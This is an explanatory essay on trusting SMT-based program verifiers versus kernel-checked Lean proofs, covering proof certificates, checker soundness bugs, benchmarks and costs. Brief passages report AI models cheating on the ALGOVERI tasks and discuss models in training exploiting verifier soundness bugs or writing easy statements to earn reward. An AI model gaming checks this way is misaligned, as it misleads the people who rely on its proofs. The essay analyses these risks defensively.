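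Carcara can also fill in missing detail. An Alethe certificate may include a true statement about integer inequalities without justifying it, and checking such a step can be as hard as solving the original problem. Lachnitt and colleagues count these steps as holes. Carcara can send most of the holes in veriT's proofs to cvc5, which returns a more detailed proof.

Mohamed and colleagues compared several of these tools on 5,000 problems that Sledgehammer had generated and on 24,817 from a solver competition:

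| Solver and checker | Problems | Proofs from the solver | Proofs checked | Checked with no holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| veriT and Isabelle | Sledgehammer | 2,211 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | Sledgehammer | 2,868 | 2,866 | 2,847 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | competition | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| cvc5 and Ethos | competition | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | competition | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

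On the Sledgehammer problems, replay rarely failed, and Lean-SMT took less than a second for 98% of the proofs and less than five seconds for the rest. Isabelle was faster on short proofs but slowed down more on long ones. On the competition problems, Lean-SMT could check only 71% of cvc5's proofs. It usually took no more than ten times as long as Ethos, which seems a reasonable slowdown in exchange for relying only on Lean's kernel.

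SMTCoq's perfect record covers only problems that an old solver could prove, none of which contains quantifiers. Dafny and Verus put quantified axioms in their queries, so the record is weak evidence of how well SMTCoq would handle those queries. Lean-SMT's results may also not carry over to program verification, because Verus's queries often combine quantifiers, arithmetic and algebraic data types, and none of the competition categories in the test included such data types.

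### What certificates cost a program verifier

Shah and colleagues write that program verifiers don't check solver proofs in practice. One reason is that Z3's older proof format omits much of the detail and doesn't cover all of Z3's theories. Z3 gained a newer format in 2022, based on the same kind of propagation as LRAT. Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues wrote a checker for it in Rocq, described in *Verifying Z3 RUP Proofs with the Interactive Theorem Provers Coq/Rocq and Agda*. They have proved the checker correct for Boolean variables, but not yet for integers and other data.

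Producing the proofs can also slow the solver down. Shah and colleagues measured the share of queries that each solver could answer within 60 seconds:

| Queries from | Z3 without proofs | Z3 with proofs | cvc5 with proofs | Sundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| F\* | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

(The Verus row covers the 4,086 queries that Shah and colleagues set aside while developing Sundance.)

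All the queries came from projects that people had already verified with Z3, which gives it an unfair advantage over the other solvers. But this doesn't explain the difference between Z3's results with and without proof production. A Dafny programmer who turned on proof production could lose about a third of the queries, while an F\* programmer would lose very few.

The SMT solver Sundance always produces proofs. Shah and colleagues kept it to 13,612 lines of Rust, plus an existing SAT solver, by supporting only what verifiers need and doing little preprocessing. Its proofs use the eDRAT format, which records every piece of theory reasoning as a clause. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) introduced this format and checkers for two theories. In each checker, an unverified program fills in the details and a program verified in Lean checks them.

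Shah and colleagues checked the proof behind every "unsatisfiable" answer that Sundance gave in their tests. All the checks succeeded except one, which timed out. However, they had extended the checking tool so that it can use other SMT solvers to check whether a theory clause is valid. The test is still useful because a single clause is much easier to check than a 6,000-line query, but a solver remains in the trusted base wherever the tool relies on one.

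### Certifying Verus's queries

Philipp's AI agents extended Z3 itself to write certificates like the one for a = b. When Z3 can't justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, which always fails the check. The checker starts at the empty clause and works back through the hints, so it rejects a proof because of a hole only if the refutation depends on that hole.

These certificates have two checkers, one generated from Isabelle definitions and one written in Rust and verified with Verus. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the 3,726 queries from his 20 packages. The other 16 involved bit-vectors. A separate verified tool turned them into clauses for a SAT solver and checked the solver's LRAT proofs, much as bv_decide does.

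The total time was close to that of Verus's own run, but it hides large differences between packages:

| Packages | Queries | Verus (seconds) | Certification and validation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for logic programs | 1,944 | 75 | 545 |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 | 743 |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 | 32 |
| 17 examples | 193 | 21 | 26 |
| All | 3,726 | 1,405 | 1,345 |

The totals are similar only because Verus was very slow on the SMT checker. Without Verus, certification took about five times as long as verification. Philipp ran everything on one laptop that was doing other work, so the times are approximate.

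All 20 packages are Philipp's own, so the perfect success rate doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. About 95% of the queries come from his three checkers, and an agent wrote eight of the 17 examples to find out which features the certificate format needed. The format therefore covers this code partly because the agents built it to. Queries that use strings or Z3's built-in arrays get no certificate.

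Verus's standard library is a better test because Verus's developers wrote it for other purposes. In a separate run, the tools certified 95.9% of its proof obligations. Most of the 87 failures involved nonlinear arithmetic or real numbers. The success rate is still high, but it comes from a single library.

Philipp suggests using certified verdicts as the reward when training coding models, because a model would then gain nothing from a wrong answer by the solver. It could still gain from bugs in Verus's front end, which these certificates don't catch.

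### Checkers that accepted false proofs

A certificate is only as reliable as its checker. Philipp found soundness bugs in three unverified SAT proof checkers by comparing their results with those of his verified checkers.

One is in lrat-check, a program that comes with the widely used checker drat-trim. It accepts a certificate that goes straight to the empty clause with no hint at all. For the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y", which are both true when y is true, the whole false proof is:

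```
3   0   0
```

The checker should have noticed that an empty hint can't lead to a contradiction. Someone had already reported this bug and proposed a fix.

Version 0.2.0 of lrat-trim wrongly accepts a refutation of the clauses "x or not x" and "not x", which are both true when x is false. The first clause is true whatever x is, but lrat-trim treats it as if it required x to be true. The developer has confirmed the bug, and the development version already rejects the proof.

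The bug in drat-trim itself is that it reads a number starting with 0 as octal (base 8), so it reads −010 as −8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the second requirement is written as −010, drat-trim reads the formula as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false. Checking the later steps carefully would not help, because drat-trim has already misread the formula.

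### A valid proof of a different problem

Sundance had a more unusual bug, in which the proof itself was correct. Query files can add assertions temporarily with a "push" command and withdraw them with "pop". Philipp gives this example, in simplified form:

```
push
assert x = 1
pop
assert x = 2
check
```

By the time of the check, the first assertion is gone, so the query has the solution x = 2. But Sundance ignored push and pop and collected both assertions. It answered "unsatisfiable" and produced a valid proof that x can't equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, since the clauses it received have no solution. Sundance's developers plan to fix the bug.

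A checker can prevent this kind of failure only if it ties the certificate to the original query. That requires several things:

- The checker must read the query file with its own parser, including commands such as push and pop, and must not rely on the solver's copy.
- Every assumption that the refutation uses must be an assertion still in force at the time of the check.
- The certificate must justify every change to those assertions, including their conversion into clauses.
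- Any name that the certificate introduces must be new.

Philipp's SMT checkers enforce these rules. If a certificate refutes an assumption that isn't in the query, the checkers give it a separate verdict that doesn't count as certified. The program that matches certificates with queries doesn't need to be trusted, because a wrong match only makes the check fail.

Replay in Isabelle or Lean provides most of this protection automatically. The user's goal is a formula inside the prover, and the final theorem must match it. If cvc5 had proved something else, the replayed steps wouldn't combine into a proof of the goal, and the kernel wouldn't produce the theorem. For a program verifier, someone must also show that the query correctly represents the program, for example by validating the front end's translation.

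An external checker's parser remains in the trusted base, and mistakes there are easy to overlook. For ordinary SMT queries, Philipp had two separately written parsers and compared their output on about 6,200 files without finding a difference. The parser for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers has no second parser to compare it with. An independent review introduced 18 deliberate mistakes into it, and the agents' tests missed 15. Three of the missed mistakes could have led to false certifications, including one that made the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 mistakes.

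## Whether SMT automation is worth a larger trusted base

Few developers certify their solver's answers yet. Most either trust Dafny or Verus as it is or produce a proof that a kernel checks. The second option used to take far more labour, but the difference shrank quickly during 2026.

### What the automation saves

*miniF2F* is a collection of 488 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, split into two halves of 244. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* translates them into Dafny. Dafny proved 95 problems in the test half (38.9%) and 106 in the other half (43.4%) from their statements alone, with empty proofs. One of the problems it proved this way is the first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never have a common factor above 1. An AI prover's Lean proof of the same fact takes about 20 lines because it spells out steps such as 21n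 + 4 = (7n + 1) + (14n + 3).

These percentages overstate the gain from trusting a solver. Lean's grind tactic, which works somewhat like an SMT solver but has its proofs checked by the kernel, proved 79 of the 244 test problems (32.4%). Dafny proved 16 more than grind, solving 28 problems that grind couldn't but failing on 12 that grind proved.

Dafny's results also rely on a hand-written file of axioms, although 71% of the problems it proved unaided don't need that file. One of the printed definitions illustrates the danger. It gives the logarithm of any real number x these properties:

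- log(x) > 0 exactly when x > 1.
- log(x) < 0 exactly when 0 < x < 1.
- log(x) = 0 exactly when x = 1.

If x is 0, none of the conditions on the right holds, so log(0) would have to be a number that isn't positive, negative or zero, and a proof that mentions log(0) could prove anything. Mathlib constructs the logarithm instead of postulating it, so this kind of mistake couldn't produce a contradiction there.

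For programs, the best comparison is *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026), which provides matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting, red-black trees and maximum flow. Models had to write the program and the proof, and could revise them after seeing error messages. A language model then filtered out answers that cheated or used an easier algorithm than the one requested.

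| Model | Answers counted | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | all that the tool accepted | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | those that also passed the filter | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | all that the tool accepted | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | those that also passed the filter | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Models did much better in Dafny, but the solver can't fully explain this, because Verus also relies on Z3 and GPT-5.3 Codex did no better in Verus than in Lean. Zhao and colleagues give other reasons. Dafny has unbounded integers and manages memory automatically, while Verus programs must follow Rust's ownership rules and use fixed-width integers. Verus is also rare in the models' training data, and they kept making syntax errors in it. In Lean, they often cited lemmas that don't exist.

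### How kernel-checked proofs became cheap

In May 2026, AI provers could do only part of the work of verifying code in Lean. Klaus and colleagues at Runtime Verification describe a function that returns the smallest of several limits. An AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about it, including that the result never exceeds one of the limits. It first proved a lemma that the smaller of a and b is at most b, the kind of fact an SMT solver settles almost instantly. Four other theorems about the function still had "sorry" in place of a proof, and people had to find the loop invariants for the project's other code.

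By October, models were finding invariants themselves. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a Verus specification and a correct program. When the benchmark came out in May, the best model wrote an accepted Verus proof on its first attempt for only 14% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem, and every proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

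One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly moves the last digit of cur to the end of res, so for 123 the pair (cur, res) goes through these values:

(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

Opus found the invariant that continuing from the current pair always leads to the same final answer. It wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in roughly two minutes.

Serbanuta and colleagues also had Opus write Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It succeeded on 49, at a median of 6.1 minutes and $0.92 per problem. In Lean, it proved all 65 theorems for the 47 of these problems that matched, at a median of 8.8 minutes per theorem. Each side of the comparison had an advantage, since the Lean agents had tools and worked examples that the Verus run lacked, and Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs in training. The comparison still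 suggests that the SMT solver now saves some minutes and cents on problems of this size, and seldom determines whether a model can find a proof.

Other results from late 2026 narrow the gap. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon Web Services system in which one agent can delegate lemmas to hundreds of others. It resolved all 77 ALGOVERI tasks in Lean, but "resolved" includes proving a statement false, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 7.8% and 11.7% from February. In another benchmark, EasyProver proved 588 of 600 verification conditions and refuted nine more, while earlier specialized provers had managed at most 3%. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools solved between 93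 and 100 of the tasks in a separate set of 100 software-verification tasks in Lean.

Models can also handle much larger projects if they have an existing version to follow. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks.

Ganguly and colleagues generated new, harder theorems about Rust programs translated into Lean. Given 30 minutes per theorem, EasyProver proved only 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the claims about edge cases but 31.0% of the explicit contracts. They didn't try an SMT-based verifier on the same programs, so we don't know whether a solver would have done better.

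### What the Lean projects still trust

The largest example of this approach in industry is SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Microsoft uses in Windows and Azure Linux. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,680 lines of Rust with about 237,000 lines of Lean. Agents wrote proofs for some 5,100 theorems. One part of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, originally took about six months. An agent can now formalize, implement and verify another algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, so at $4 a line, all 16,680 lines would cost about $67,000. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, preview builds of Windows already use the verified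 code for ML-KEM and the SHA-3 hash functions.

Neither this project nor Runtime Verification's relies on an SMT solver's word, but both trust much more than Lean's kernel:

| | SymCrypt | Runtime Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from Rust | Charon and Aeneas | Charon and Aeneas, or Hax |
| Compiled code used in proofs | native_decide and bv_decide | bv_decide, for one target |
| Models written by hand | 133 low-level operations and some library functions | simplified copies of functions that the tools can't translate |
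| Not proved | resistance to timing attacks | four of the theorems about the function above |

Aeneas does much the same job as the front end of Verus. Front ends caused some of the most worrying bugs in Dafny and Verus, so replacing the solver with a kernel removes less risk than you would expect from the line counts.

However, people can test Aeneas's output more directly than a verification condition, because the output is a program they can run, while a verification condition is a formula. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of their translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results always matched those of the Rust originals. SymCrypt's developers similarly test their models of processor instructions against real hardware.

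### Searching with a solver and keeping only replayed proofs

One can also let a solver find the proof and accept the result only after a kernel has checked it. The Lean tactic *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) works this way. It sends a goal to an SMT solver. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", crush either replays the solver's steps or uses Lean's own tactics to prove the goal from the facts the solver needed.

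He and colleagues tested crush on 754 verification conditions, some of which they wrote themselves. The solver settled 709, and crush produced kernel-checked proofs for 693 of them. Requiring a kernel-checked proof therefore lost only 16 conditions, about 2%. The grind tactic, which uses no external solver, proved 641. The solver's search added 52 proofs without adding the solver to the trusted base. A model could try the 61 conditions that crush did not prove, which would cost about $73 if they were as hard as the VeriContest theorems.

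As with other replay tools, a mistake in translating the goal can only make the proof fail. This matters more for crush because it lets users define how the solver represents their own functions and doesn't check that the definitions are right.

The mixed policy is harder to apply to Dafny and Verus, since nobody designed them for it. Z3 fails on about a third of Dafny's queries when it has to produce proofs, and certification took about five times as long as verification for most of Philipp's Verus code. But only the attempts that pass need to be certified. If a model succeeds on its twentieth attempt and each attempt takes one minute to verify, certification adds about five minutes to the 20. The front end is still in the trusted base unless someone validates it too.

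Keeping the proof can also reduce maintenance. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* points out that solvers are unstable, and that renaming a variable or switching solver versions can make a proof fail. A Dafny user may therefore have to repair the proof of a program that hasn't changed. A Lean script that no longer calls the solver avoids this problem, though new versions of Lean and its libraries can also break scripts.

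### An internal tool

Whether a smaller trusted base is worth its price depends on how much a false proof would cost. Suppose an SMT-based verifier wrongly accepts one program in 10,000, and a kernel-checked proof costs $5 more and removes that risk. The extra $5 is worth paying only if a false proof would cost more than $50,000. This threshold is only a rough guide, because nobody knows the real error rate and a kernel wouldn't remove all of the risk.

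Dafny is the better choice for a program that merges staff rosters, where a mistake might waste someone's afternoon, especially since the realistic alternative is often no proof at all. The team should put any extra effort into reading the specification and blocking bypasses. In ALGOVERI, more than a quarter of the Dafny answers from Gemini-3 Flash that passed verification failed the later filter, for reasons unrelated to the solver.

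### A cryptographic library

A flaw in a widely used cryptographic library could easily cost more than $50,000, and attackers have a reason to look for one. The code also changes slowly, so one proof can serve for years. A new library should have kernel-checked proofs at a cost of a few dollars per line.

Existing SMT-based proofs still have value. Firefox uses code from two libraries, HACL\* and libcrux, whose developers verified it in the SMT-based language F\*. For such a library, certifying the solver's answers for each release would probably take less work than starting again in Lean. Z3 can solve almost as many F\* queries with proof output enabled as without it.

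Much of the benefit of verification would also come from either kind of tool. Ho and colleagues found a bug in code for FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme, in a function that compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers. It works as follows:

1. It records every bit position in which any pair of elements differs, as a 16-bit number d. If the arrays are equal, d is 0.
2. It subtracts 1 from d, using 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around below 0.
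3. It shifts the result right by 8 bits and returns the lowest 8 bits. The answer 255 means "equal" and 0 means "different".

If the arrays differ in all 16 positions, d is 65,535. Subtracting 1 and shifting by 8 bits, instead of the correct 16, gives 255, so the function reports that the arrays are equal. In FrodoKEM, this mistake could make decryption return a value that depends on secret data instead of rejecting the message. An SMT-based verifier with the same specification would very likely have caught the mistake too. Requiring a kernel-checked proof protects against the rarer case where a verifier accepts the faulty function.

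### A reward for months of training

When a model trains on the verifier's verdicts, we can't assume a fixed error rate of one in 10,000, because training favours whatever passes, including proofs that exploit a soundness bug the model happens to find. The harm isn't limited to one program, since the model may keep exploiting such bugs in all its later work.

The main argument for using an SMT-based verifier despite its larger trusted base is that a model must sometimes succeed to learn. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which at least one of the tested models solved 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, but only 44.3% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks. The paper therefore recommends Dafny for training smaller models. However, the tasks differed between languages, and the models are now old. By October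 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the cheaper models, could prove at least eight of a sample of ten VeriContest theorems in Lean at every setting. A lab that starts with a much weaker model may still need Dafny at first.

Ganguly and colleagues propose a reward based on Lean. One agent writes a statement, the system freezes it, and a second agent earns the reward by proving either the statement or its negation. With ordinary verification rewards, a model can't honestly prove a buggy program correct, so it can earn the reward only by cheating. Under this proposal, it can earn the same reward honestly by proving that the statement is false. The agent that writes the statements is rewarded when they turn out true or false as requested, so it could earn its reward by writing easy ones. Ganguly and colleagues filter out trivial statements, but they haven't yet trained a model this way.

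Speed needn't rule out using Lean. One service keeps copies of Lean running with Mathlib already loaded, so it processes a file in about 0.2 seconds instead of tens of seconds. The system then checks each proof separately with comparator before accepting it.

An error in Aeneas can't earn a model a false reward if the model only proves theorems about fixed Lean programs. But if the model also writes the Rust code, it might find a program that Aeneas translates incorrectly. A lab that trains a model to write verified Rust therefore needs to protect the translation too, whichever proof checker it uses. With Verus, that would mean rewarding only certified answers and regularly looking for false proofs that exploit the front end.

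### Bugs outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the tester, a Claude agent, wouldn't know the code had been verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs. It found two bugs, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

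One bug was in the Lean runtime, in every version of Lean 4 up to then. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, computing the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. A 156-byte ZIP file can list an item's size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, which makes the sum wrap around to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and may write far more than 23 bytes there.

The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. The reader took the size stated in the file without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard unzip program first checks the stated size against the size of the file.

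The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence that the proofs can be trusted than it may appear. Lean's language design already prevents most such errors, and the unverified archive reader also had no memory errors of its own. Fuzzers that look for crashes would also miss a wrong result that caused no crash.

One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. On its own, this theorem would be true even if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged. It also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file. To prevent the archive reader's crash, someone would have had to state and prove that the reader never requests more memory than the file can justify, whichever kernel or solver they used.
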